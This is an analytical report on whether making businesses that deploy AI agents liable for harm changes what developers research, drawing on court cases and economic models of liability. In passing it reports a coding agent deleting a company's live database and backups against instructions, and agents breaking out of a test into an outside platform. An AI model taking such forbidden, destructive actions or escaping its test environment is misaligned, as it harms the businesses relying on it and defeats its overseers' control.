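# Whether liability on businesses that deploy AI agents changes what AI developers research

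## Who pays when a deployed AI agent causes harm, and why it might matter for research

Deployer liability is a rule that requires a business that deploys an AI system to compensate the people the system harms. This business, the deployer, often did not build the system. It pays for access to a model, or for a product that runs on one, and the company that trained the model, the developer, may be one or more contracts removed from the injured person. Economists of accident law have long studied whether costs imposed on the buyer of a product also affect the maker. AI raises the further question of whether a developer affected by those costs builds the same kind of system more carefully or switches to a different kind.

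The choice at stake is mainly between agents and tools. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions with little step-by-step human approval. Herbosch, in *Liability for AI Agents*, describes such systems as able to interact with their environment independently, often with minimal or no human oversight. A tool answers or assists within a narrow task, and a person decides what to do with the result. The boundary is hard to draw in a statute or a research budget because one model can serve as either. A coding assistant that suggests a command for an engineer to run is a tool, but the same model becomes an agent when it has permission to run the command itself.

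### The parties and the basic law

An accident in the spring of 2026 shows how many companies can stand between a model and the people it affects. PocketOS, which serves car-rental businesses, was using Cursor's coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, the agent was working on a task in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it deleted the live database and its backups from the cloud host Railway. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reported that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked. Anthropic was the developer, Cursor had built a product on the model, and PocketOS was the deployer. The deletion harmed both PocketOS and the car-rental businesses, whose service it disrupted.

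Blame in such a case can fall on several parties. The agent guessed when it should have checked. PocketOS had created an access token for routine work without realising that it also gave access to the live system, and the deletion went through without requiring human confirmation, according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*. The AI Incident Database records that Railway helped to recover the data and then patched its safeguards.

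In most jurisdictions, only a legal person (a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises) can owe duties or pay damages. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* points out that AI agents are not legal persons. Some person or company must therefore be liable for what the agent did, on one of three legal grounds.

To prove negligence, a victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused their loss. A victim suing an AI developer would have to show that the company was at fault in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model.

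Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every sensible precaution. The victim must still prove that the product or activity caused the harm and, in most product cases, that the product had a defect. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful.

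Contractual liability comes from a promise and ordinarily applies only between the parties to the contract. A deployer can claim against its supplier under their contract, which may include an indemnity (a promise to cover losses from specified claims) and a liability cap (a limit on what one side can recover from the other). An injured person who is not a party to that contract usually cannot rely on it.

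### Why the deployer is usually first in line

The best-known example involves a small sum. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot said that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and a page linked in the chatbot's answer ruled out claims after travel. Relying on the chatbot, Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for the flights there and back. Moffatt then exchanged emails with the airline for months without getting a refund, although an airline representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

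Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence involving careless false statements, and awarded $650.88 in damages, for a total of $812.02 with interest and fees.

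Moffatt had good reason to sue only the airline. It had sold the tickets, and the false statement appeared on its website. The duty of care also depended on the relationship between a service provider and its customer, which a software supplier in the background would not have had. Air Canada gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the decision names no supplier. A customer in Moffatt's position could hardly have known whom else to sue. The fix also began with the deployer, when the airline's representative wrote that the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

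It is debatable how widely the ruling applies. Business Law Today cautions that it did not come from a court, but treats it as a reminder that companies are responsible for their AI tools. The case also involved a tool rather than an agent, since the chatbot gave advice and Moffatt decided to buy. The reasoning still extends fairly naturally to agents, because a business that is responsible for what its chatbot says will struggle to deny responsibility for a purchase or deletion its agent made. California has already ruled out Air Canada's defence by statute. Srinivasan (2026) notes that, since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

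Sometimes the developer is the first to face a claim. This can happen because it is also the deployer, as when a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for the AI summaries in its search results (discussed in Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). It can also happen when people sue the developer directly over a product they used themselves; Axios counted a dozen such lawsuits against OpenAI. These cases make it harder to tell whether customers' liability affects developers, because a developer that becomes more cautious in 2026 may be responding to claims against itself.

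### From a claim to a research plan

For deployer liability to alter research, five things have to happen in turn:

1. An agent causes a harm that someone can prove and put a price on.
2. A judgment or a settlement makes the deployer pay for it.
3. The cost returns to the developer, because the deployer claims under an indemnity, insists on a lower price or buys less. This step is called transmission.
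4. The returned cost is large enough, next to what agents earn, to enter the developer's plans.
5. The developer changes the kind of system it works towards, and does more than add to its safety budget.

The chain fails if any one condition fails. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about one time in six. Those odds are only an illustration, but they show why even strong evidence for one step does little to establish the whole chain. Moffatt's case supports the first two steps but provides no evidence on transmission. Even if Air Canada had a supplier and a right to recover from it, $812.02 would have been too little to affect the supplier's research.

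Deployers may not pay for some harms. The main American statute against hacking, for instance, applies only to intentional acts, and intent is difficult to establish when an agent acted without direction. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, but for which no one would be liable under current law. Developers can still lose revenue without a lawsuit, because a business that reads about PocketOS can refuse to give an agent access to its database.

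The rival view is that contracts routinely leave the risk with deployers, who accept it because agents are worth having, so research on agents goes on as before. Deployers would then manage the risk themselves, by narrowing agents' permissions or requiring human sign-off, and developers would not need to change anything. Recent legal commentary gives this view some support. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that it is difficult to hold the provider of a defective model liable under product-liability rules, and that contracts divide the loss between deployer and provider but give the injured person nothing. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) likewise finds that gaps in liability for agents remain, especially for model developers.

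If the rival view is right, research agendas would stay the same, and developers would also have too little reason to make their agents safer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adopts the economist Steven Shavell's principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. Where several parties can each reduce it, a rule that spares one of them encourages that party to spend too little on prevention. A developer that never pays for the harm its agents cause would be in that position.

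### Three different effects on a developer

"Changing what developers do" can mean several things, and the PocketOS accident helps to distinguish them. Suppose the developer of the model did end up bearing the cost of many such deletions.

The developer might increase its safety investment, which is its spending on making a given kind of system less likely to cause harm. For example, it could train the model to check which environment it is in before deleting anything, and test that it does. The agent would make fewer mistakes but stay as independent as before.

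The developer might instead sell a less autonomous agent that waits for a person's approval before every irreversible command. This would probably have saved PocketOS's data, but the approval step is a product setting that the developer can relax for the next customer, and adding it need not change the research behind the agent.

To change its research direction, a developer would move people and computing power away from agents that work alone for long stretches and towards, say, systems that draft a command, explain what it would destroy and leave an engineer to run it. That decision affects which systems exist some years later, and the developer cannot reverse it with a software update.

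Most claims for liability concern its effect on product safety. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites legal scholars who expect companies to design safer products if they are liable for harm their agents cause. Calo told Axios that negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. Both predictions are plausible, but both could come true even if every leading developer kept building more autonomous agents.

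### Why the question is live in 2026

Some advocates want to use liability to steer research. One proposal would impose strict liability on the developers and hosts of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level ability. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could collect the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. Systems that are narrow, weak or passive, or that their makers can show to be controllable, would fall under ordinary fault-based rules. Their lower expected liability costs are meant to encourage developers to build them instead. This proposal targets developers directly, whereas a rule that makes only deployers pay would steer research only if deployers passed the pressure on to developers.

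*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes how researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center sort AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips, counts as low-risk with a clear owner, so the organisation behind it stays responsible. The troubling category is high-risk systems with no accountable owner. The framework gives developers a reason to keep their agents answerable to someone, but much less reason to prefer narrow tools.

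The US administration has made liability central to its case against new AI rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that nothing would do more for safety than to hold AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (FedScoop, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He was attacking what he called the labs' request for a liability exemption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something narrower, a waiver of antitrust law for certain safety conversations between companies, though OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for AI harms. Bessent later told CNBC that the labs "need to take responsibility for themselves", and he held OpenAI's management responsible for the July incident in which its agents broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face (Pringle,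 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser until March, argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline the labs.

By October this had become a general preference for existing liability law over new rules. On 9 October the administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm, but did not specify the consequences if they failed to. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents, partly because both the developer and the deployer shape how a model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes uncertainty about whether existing liability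 law fits such systems, and predicts that the spread of agents will increase it.

The administration's officials speak of creators, but existing law, as Moffatt's case shows, often gives the injured person a claim against the business that used the creation. Where that happens, the policy affects developers only to the extent that deployers can pass the costs back to them. The AI critic Gary Marcus objects to the administration's position on other grounds. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but denies that this is an argument against regulating them. Stanciuc describes bills from some members of Congress that would make developers themselves liable. The more of these provisions Congress enacts, the less the effect on developers will depend on what deployers can pass back.

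## Economic theory: when it makes no difference who is liable

In the simplest economic model of a sale, deployers pass their whole liability cost back to the developer by paying less for the agent, without needing an indemnity or a lawsuit. A business that expects an agent to cost it 20 in claims will offer 20 less for the agent than it would if the developer had to pay those claims. In this model, the choice of whom to make liable changes the price of an agent but not whether anyone builds it.

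The argument began with Coase (1960), who imagined in *The Problem of Social Cost* a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's land and destroy crops. A third steer in the herd destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping that steer costs $3 in compensation. If not, the farmer will offer up to $3 a year to keep the herd at two, and the cattle-raiser gives up that money by keeping the third steer. Either way, the steer has to earn more than $3 to be worth keeping, so the herd ends up the same size. Coase concluded that the result is "independent of the legal position" as long as bargaining costs nothing, though the law still affects which neighbour is richer.

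Economists later applied the same reasoning to products that injure their buyers. Hamada (1976), in *Liability rules and income distribution in product liability*, was among the first to model buyers who know the risks exactly. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives a numerical example. A product costs 10 to make and causes its buyer an expected loss of 9 (the size of the possible loss times its probability). Precautions costing 2 would cut the expected loss to 3. If the maker owes injured buyers nothing, a careless firm can charge 10, but an informed buyer adds the expected loss and sees a full price of 19. A careful firm charges 12, for a full price of 15, and takes the careless firm's customers. If firms must instead pay for every injury, the careful firm charges 15 and the buyer has no expected loss to add. The full price is 15 under both rules, and firms take the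 same precautions.

PocketOS was a victim of this kind when it lost its own database. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that liability adds little to the safety of many products, partly because firms whose products hurt customers lose sales anyway. That reasoning is weaker when the victim is a stranger, who can't stop buying a product they never bought.

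In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) studied the harm that users of products such as guns and lawnmowers do to strangers. They proved that making users alone liable is enough if users can pay for all the harm they do and can see how safe a product is when they buy it. Such users handle the product carefully, pay extra for safety features that are worth their cost, and stop buying when another unit would do more harm than good.

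### An agent and a tool

Suppose a developer can sell a deployer either an agent or a tool. The agent is worth 100 to the deployer and causes expected harm of 20 to other people. The tool is worth 70 and causes expected harm of 2. Production costs are zero, and the developer charges the most that the deployer will pay.

| Product | Who is liable | Price | Claims the developer pays | Developer keeps |
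|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Developer | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Agent | Deployer | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Tool | Developer | 70 | 2 | 68 |
| Tool | Deployer | 68 | 0 | 68 |

The developer earns 80 from the agent and 68 from the tool whoever is liable, so it sells the agent. If the agent's expected harm rises to 35, the developer earns only 65 from it under either rule, so it sells the tool instead. The two products are equally profitable when the agent's expected harm is 32, because the agent then causes 30 more in expected harm than the tool and provides 30 more in value.

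It does matter, though, whether either company is liable at all. If victims had to bear their own losses, the agent would sell for 100 and the tool for 70, however much damage the agent did. In this model, making the deployer liable where neither company was liable before can therefore change what a developer sells, but moving existing liability between the two companies cannot.

Market power alone does not change the result. The example already gives the developer all the bargaining power, and if it refuses to indemnify its customers, it must still accept a lower price, because informed customers will offer only 80. Under fierce competition, the developer would have no margin to lose, and deployers would keep the gains. They would still choose the agent if its harm was below 32 and the tool if it was above, so their liability would reduce the developer's sales instead of its price. Shavell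 reaches a similar conclusion about precautions, because a firm with market power wants to keep its costs down as much as any other firm does, although it sells too few units. But Hay and Spier, whose model assumes perfect competition, expect that liability would also change prices in less competitive markets, though not necessarily for the better.

### Deployers who cannot pay

The benchmark fails if the deployer is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages it could owe. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 has no more to lose from a $100,000 accident than from a $30,000 one. Such people take up dangerous activities too readily and then take too little care. Under strict liability, those with few enough assets take no care at all. They also have less reason to insure, because in this example 70% of the premium for full cover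 would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

The agent's expected harm of 35 could come from a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident costing 35,000. The tool could cause the same accident, but much more rarely. If the deployer has only 8,750, it expects to pay a quarter of the harm from either product, which is 8.75 for the agent and 0.5 for the tool. It will then offer up to 91.25 for the agent and 69.5 for the tool, so the developer goes back to selling agents. A developer that was itself liable, and could pay, would have chosen the tool.

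The resulting mistake can be large. When deployers pay for only a quarter of the harm, the agent stays more profitable than the tool until its expected harm reaches 122, which is well above what the agent is worth to the business using it.

A deployer is most likely to be unable to pay for the harm it causes when losses are rare and very large, particularly if the deployer is small. By contrast, Air Canada could easily pay Jake Moffatt $812.02, and a company that faces many small claims of that sort will bear nearly all of their cost. Shifting liability to the developer does not always solve the problem, because the developer may also have too few assets to cover a very large loss. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

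### Risks that deployers cannot see

Consider again the agent with an expected harm of 20, sold to deployers who can pay. Suppose the developer can halve the harm with a fix that costs 4, such as extra safety training. A liable developer makes the fix because it saves 10 in claims, leaving the developer with 86 instead of 80. If the deployer is liable and can see the fix, the deployer will pay 90 for the improved agent, and the developer again keeps 86.

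If only the deployer is liable and cannot tell a fixed agent from an unfixed one, it will not pay more for the fixed one. A developer would be left with 76 if it made the fix and 80 if it did not. Promising deployers that the agent is fixed does not solve the problem, because even if they believed the promise and paid 90, the developer would earn more by skipping the fix. Deployers who understand this offer 80 and get the unfixed agent. Hay and Spier set this case aside by assuming that buyers can observe safety, while De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) build a model of AI around it in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*.

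Safety work that deployers cannot see may also affect research direction. A deployer can seldom check how a developer trained or tested an agent, but it can usually see whether a product acts alone or waits for a person. Suppose the agent's harm is 35 and a fix costing 4 would again halve it. A liable developer would make the fix and keep 78.5, compared with 68 for the tool. If deployers are liable instead and cannot see the fix, they will offer at most 65 for any agent, so the developer will choose the tool. Deployer liability would then move the developer towards tools because it had failed to make agents safer. This loses 10.5 of value per sale in the example, although someone who doubts that such fixes work might still prefer the outcome.

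Deployers can also be wrong about the risk. If the agent's true harm is 35 but deployers believe it is 15, they will pay 85 for it, and the developer will keep selling agents. Making the developer liable removes this problem, because its costs then reflect the claims that actually arrive. Deployers can also overestimate the harm. A business that has just read about a deleted database might put the harm at 40 when it is 20, and buy the tool although the agent would have served it better. Shavell sees no general reason to expect buyers to err in one direction, since they may exaggerate vivid dangers such as plane crashes and overlook dangers that look innocuous.

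He does expect commercial customers to judge risk better than consumers, because they buy repeatedly, buy in quantity and make calculated decisions. He also expects buyers to know little about products when they do not understand how those products work. Both descriptions fit a business buying an AI agent. The second probably matters more for now, because few deployers have used agents long enough to know how often the agents cause expensive accidents.

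These errors can show up in contracts. In Shavell's account, informed buyers of commercial freezers might get a warranty on the motor but not on the cooling system, because this encourages the maker to build a reliable motor and the buyer to maintain the cooling system. By contrast, buyers of electric pencil sharpeners who do not know that the machines can throw off slivers of wood will accept a disclaimer for sliver injuries, because coverage seems worthless to them. Similarly, a deployer may accept a disclaimer in an AI contract because it is better placed than the developer to prevent the harm, or because it does not know that the harm is likely.

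Bargaining costs are a further obstacle. Coase called his own assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic" because the parties have to find each other, negotiate, draft a contract and then check that the other side keeps to it. In the example, the fix costs 4 and saves 10, a gain of 6. If specifying and verifying the fix would cost a deployer more than 6, the two sides won't make a deal, whereas a liable developer could make the fix without consulting anyone. Replacing the agent with the tool at a harm of 35 gains only 3, so bargaining costs above 3 could prevent a deployer from commissioning the tool. Paying a lower price takes much less negotiation. A deployer's liability may therefore reduce the developer's revenue without any agreement on what the developer should change.

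### Making the developer pay the shortfall

Hay and Spier proposed a remedy for users who cannot pay in full, which they call residual-manufacturer liability. The user pays for the accident up to the value of its assets, and the manufacturer pays the rest.

If the agent causes harm of 35 and deployers can pay a quarter of the claims, the deployer expects to pay 8.75 and the developer 26.25. The deployer offers 91.25 for the agent, and the developer keeps 65 after paying its share of the claims. The developer gets 69.5 for the tool, pays 1.5 in claims and keeps 68, so it prefers the tool, as it did when deployers could pay in full.

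Users also control part of the risk, and the manufacturer in the model cannot supervise them after the sale. Making the manufacturer pay for everything would be simpler, but it would give a deployer little reason to restrict what an agent can access. Under the residual rule, the deployer still takes too little care because someone else bears some of the loss, but it takes more care than it would if it were immune. Hay and Spier prove that when all users are alike, no other way of dividing strict liability does better than the residual rule.

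Making manufacturers cover the damages that users can't pay can backfire when some users cause more harm than others. Hay and Spier describe a product that costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine per cent of its users do no harm and value it at $12.99. The other 1% each cause $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. None of them can pay damages. If only users are liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. If manufacturers must cover the shortfall, they have to charge $13 to cover the average claim of $3, which is one cent more than the harmless users will pay. Those users stop buying, the price rises to $310, and only the harmful users still buy.

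Similarly, a developer that charged all deployers the same price might lose a firm that uses an agent to sort internal files and keep one that lets an agent make payments. A developer that hosts its own model can partly avoid this by pricing risky uses differently or refusing them, whereas the manufacturer in Hay and Spier's example cannot tell its customers apart.

Differences in wealth cause another distortion. A solvent user who bought the same product as an insolvent one would pay for accidents twice, once through the higher price and again when a victim sued. In Hay and Spier's model, manufacturers respond by selling solvent users a separate product with more safety features than are worth having. Where most users are solvent, it is better to hold only users liable.

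Their analysis also omits legal costs and assumes a single manufacturer. They ask where responsibility should end when several suppliers contribute to a harm, and give the example of the Oklahoma City bombing, which involved fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck. The same question applies to Anthropic, Cursor and Railway in the PocketOS accident.

Other remedies act on the deployer instead. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines rules that let only those with enough money or insurance engage in a dangerous activity. Such rules can shut out poorer firms whose use of the product would have been worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful otherwise.

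### From a lower price to a different product

Deployer liability can cost a developer a good deal of money without altering what it builds. Let *V* be a product's value to the deployer, *H* its expected harm and *s* the share of that harm for which deployers actually expect to pay. If deployers judge the risks correctly, the developer prefers the tool only when

*s* × (*H*<sub>agent</sub> − *H*<sub>tool</sub>) > *V*<sub>agent</sub> − *V*<sub>tool</sub>.

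In the example the right-hand side is 30. If deployers pay for all the harm, the developer switches only if the agent's harm exceeds 32. If they pay for half, it must exceed 62. Insolvency can lower *s*, but so can victims who never sue or who cannot prove what the agent did. The threshold also rises as agents improve. If the agent were worth 200 instead of 100, its harm would have to exceed 132 even if deployers paid in full.

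A fault-based rule may not affect whether a business chooses an agent or a tool. Under negligence, a deployer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so those accidents give it no reason to value the agent less. Shavell notes that courts judge how carefully people act far more readily than whether they should have engaged in an activity at all. He allows an exception for activities that remain very dangerous despite every precaution and bring an obviously small benefit. That exception would seldom apply to a business using an agent, because the benefit is rarely so obviously small.

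Even when the harm passes the threshold, the developer may have cheaper options than changing its research direction. At a harm of 35, the agent yields a net 65 and the tool 68. An approval step might lower the agent's value to 90 and its harm to 12, leaving 78. A fix that deployers could see, costing 4 and halving the harm, would leave 78.5. Hay and Spier list comparable options for a gun maker, which can fit a mechanical lock or decline to make armour-piercing bullets. A profit-seeking maker has little reason to drop a product if a lock makes it safe enough to sell.

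A developer also has to pay for new research before earning anything from it. With the agent's harm at 35, the tool's advantage is 3 per sale. If developing a competitive tool cost 3 million more than continuing with agents, the developer would need to expect more than a million sales to justify switching. It would also need to expect the advantage to last until it had made those sales, even as its own researchers and its rivals' worked to make agents safer and more valuable.

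## Economic models of AI developers and the firms that use their systems

In the example of the agent and the tool, each product had a fixed value and a fixed expected harm. Economists have also built models in which an AI developer chooses how much to spend on making its system safer, or how much of a task the system should handle without a person. The models differ on whether liability on deployers affects those choices, mostly because their assumptions differ about what deployers know and whether people or machines cause the accidents.

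### Safety work when only deployers pay for accidents

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one developer that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. One example is travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. If it does, the agencies pay any penalties and their reputations suffer. The developer is not liable and its reputation does not suffer, so it gains from safety only if the agencies will pay more for a safer model.

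The developer moves first and decides how much data to collect for safety training. Each deployer then negotiates an access fee, already knowing how safe the model is. After that, each deployer decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally the deployers compete for customers. A deployer's cost per unit of output is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>β</sup>,

where *n* is the developer's safety data and *k* is the deployer's own. The cost *a* would remain even with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the penalty for imperfect training, which rises when fines or damages rise. The exponent β sets how quickly more data reduces accidents. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general data collected by a developer helps less with a travel agency's work than the agency's own data does.

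Each deployer has a target level of safety, which Tsoy calculates as (β*bA*/λ)<sup>1/(1+β)</sup>. Here λ is the cost of a unit of the deployer's data, and *A* is the profit a deployer loses when its unit cost goes up by one. The deployer collects just enough data to bring the developer's product up to the target. Deployers therefore collect less data when the developer does more safety work, and the finished product is safer only if the developer's work alone takes it past the target.

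This substitution limits what a penalty on deployers can do. While deployers still carry out some safety training, extra work by the developer only saves them the cost of collecting data, and that saving is all they will pay for. Its size depends on the price of data and has nothing to do with the penalty for an accident. With subscription fees, the developer's investment in this situation is

*n* = (*m*φρλ/λ<sub>p</sub>)<sup>1/(1−ρ)</sup>,

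where *m* is the number of deployers, φ is the developer's share of the gains from each negotiation and λ<sub>p</sub> is the cost of its data. The penalty *b* does not appear in the formula. Larger fines make deployers do more safety work, and the developer does the same amount as before.

An example with invented numbers shows where the developer stops responding. Suppose there are 20 deployers, the developer captures half of the gains, data costs everyone 1 per unit, β is 1 and ρ is one half. The developer's figure below includes the model's baseline safety of 1.

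| Accident stakes (*b* × *A*) | Developer's safety data | Each deployer's own data | Safety level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| 400 | 25 | 15 | 20 |

When the stakes are low, the developer does all the safety work, because each unit of its data helps 20 customers. It does more when the penalty rises, since deployers do none. Once the stakes pass 25, deployers start to train the model themselves, and every further increase in safety comes from them. Tsoy's formulas give the same pattern for other values, although they rely on approximations that require *b* to be fairly small. The formulas can't be relied on for penalties large enough to drive firms out of the market.

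The developer may also do too little. In the last row of the table, it could raise its data from 25 to 100 at a cost of 75. Each of the 20 deployers could then collect 5 fewer units and still reach the same level of safety, saving them 100 in total. But the developer would receive only half of that saving in higher fees, so it would lose 25. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem, because the deployers would gladly pay for the improvement together but each negotiates alone. In this example the product is equally safe either way, but 20 businesses separately fix a problem that the developer could have fixed more cheaply in the underlying model.

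Competition generally leads deployers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals.

Tsoy also considers a regulator moving part of the existing liability to the developer, in a version where the two companies negotiate the deployer's safety work along with the fee. The developer charges more for access, and neither company's investment or profit changes, much as in the simple model of a sale. Adding new liability for the developer on top of what deployers already owe can raise investment if safety training can prevent most of the accidents concerned. If it can't, the new liability mainly makes the business less profitable, which reduces the incentive to invest. A more direct option is to require the developer to meet a minimum level of safety, which would raise its investment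 whenever the minimum was above what it would have chosen. However, a very strict minimum could make it leave the market.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

According to Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a rule that applies only to deployers can reduce safety. They study a minimum safety standard, not liability itself. A negligence rule with a clear standard of care might have a similar effect, because a deployer that met the standard would owe nothing.

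In one simple model, a developer raises a product's safety to some level, and a deployer then raises it further. Customers pay more for a safer product. The two companies fix their shares of the revenue before either invests, and each company's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes.

Suppose the developer and deployer split the revenue equally and all the cost and revenue parameters are 1. Without a rule, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the deployer adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Each earns 0.1875. The developer has a reason to raise safety because if it did nothing, the deployer would still add only 0.25, revenue would halve and the developer would earn 0.125.

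Now a regulator requires the deployer to reach 0.49, just below the product's existing safety level of 0.5. The developer can do nothing and rely on the rule to make the deployer do all the safety work, so safety drops to 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the deployer's falls to 0.0049, barely enough to keep it in the market. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this kind of model some weak standard always lowers safety, however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also simulate a market with three deployers in different fields, in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. A standard for deployers alone made the products in two of the three fields less safe.

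A standard for both companies can do much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without any rule. The companies could not have achieved this through an informal agreement, because once the developer had invested, the deployer would have profited by doing less than it promised.

Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The costs determine how a deployer responds when the developer does little about safety. In Tsoy's model, deployers make up whatever the developer leaves undone until they reach their target, so a standard below that target changes nothing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a deployer adds the same amount of safety however little the developer has done, until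 a rule forces it to make up the shortfall.

A developer's incentive to make its AI system safe also depends on when the price is set. In Tsoy's model, deployers negotiate the fee after seeing how safe the system is, and would pay less for one that left them more safety work. If the companies instead fix their revenue shares in advance, the developer can leave that work to the deployer without losing any of its share. A developer that charges every customer the same published price is probably closer to the second case, at least until it next revises its prices.

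Tsoy's model is the better guide to strict liability on deployers, because damages that rise with the number of accidents work like the penalty *b*. It predicts that such liability won't make developers less careful, and that increasing it past a certain point won't make them more careful.

### When deployers cannot check accuracy

De Chiara and colleagues, unlike Tsoy, assume that deployers do not know how much safety work the developer has done. Their deployer is an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who asks an AI system whether to take a risky step. The system either is reliable and answers correctly, or hallucinates and is right half of the time by chance. The expert can pay to check the answer before acting on it, but the check does not catch every hallucination.

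If the expert is liable for harm to clients, the expert decides correctly when to check and when to act, because the expert bears the full cost of a mistake. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, as with the hidden safety fix in the earlier example. If the developer is liable instead, it invests to reduce the claims against it, but the expert has less reason to be careful. An expert with little reputation to lose will follow any favourable answer without checking it.

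Which rule is better depends on how good the technology already is. In the main numerical illustration, the risky step is worth 4 to the expert and has a 30% chance of going wrong. If it does, the client loses 20 and the expert's reputation suffers a loss of 4. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. These values imply the following:

| Reliability before the developer invests | Reliability if the developer is liable | Joint profit, deployer liable | Joint profit, developer liable |
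|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 89% | 2.04 | 2.19 |

Joint profit here also measures the benefit to society, because the damages fully compensate the victims. When the system is reliable less than about 65% of the time, careful checking is worth more than the accuracy the developer would add. Above that level, the added accuracy is worth more, and above roughly 89% even a liable expert would stop checking. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change from liability for deployers to liability for developers as AI improves.

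The answer in the model is simpler for activities that are worth doing even without the AI's advice. The expert makes the same decisions about these activities no matter who is liable, so making the developer liable improves the AI's accuracy without making the expert less careful. Many routine business tasks probably belong in this group.

The case for making only the deployer liable rests on the deployer's willingness to check the system's work, but a business gives up that checking when it hands a task to an agent. If an agent takes fifty steps before anyone looks at its work, checking each step would use up most of the time the agent saves. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, deployer liability never does better than developer liability when checking costs too much for what it catches. They wrote about systems that advise, so applying the result to agents is an inference, but it follows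 directly from how they treat the cost of checking.

In these models, developer liability can make an expert too cautious. For example, a doctor who cares a lot about reputation and does not expect to check the AI may refuse to use it. The developer may also invest less when experts get better at catching errors, because it expects fewer claims.

A compromise would make the developer liable only if the expert had checked the answer. This encourages checking, sometimes too much of it, and requires courts to establish whether the expert checked. It also fails once the system is good enough that experts stop checking, since the developer then owes nothing and has no reason to improve accuracy. Sharing the damages between the developer and the expert has a similar drawback, because a larger share for the expert improves decisions about checking but reduces the developer's investment.

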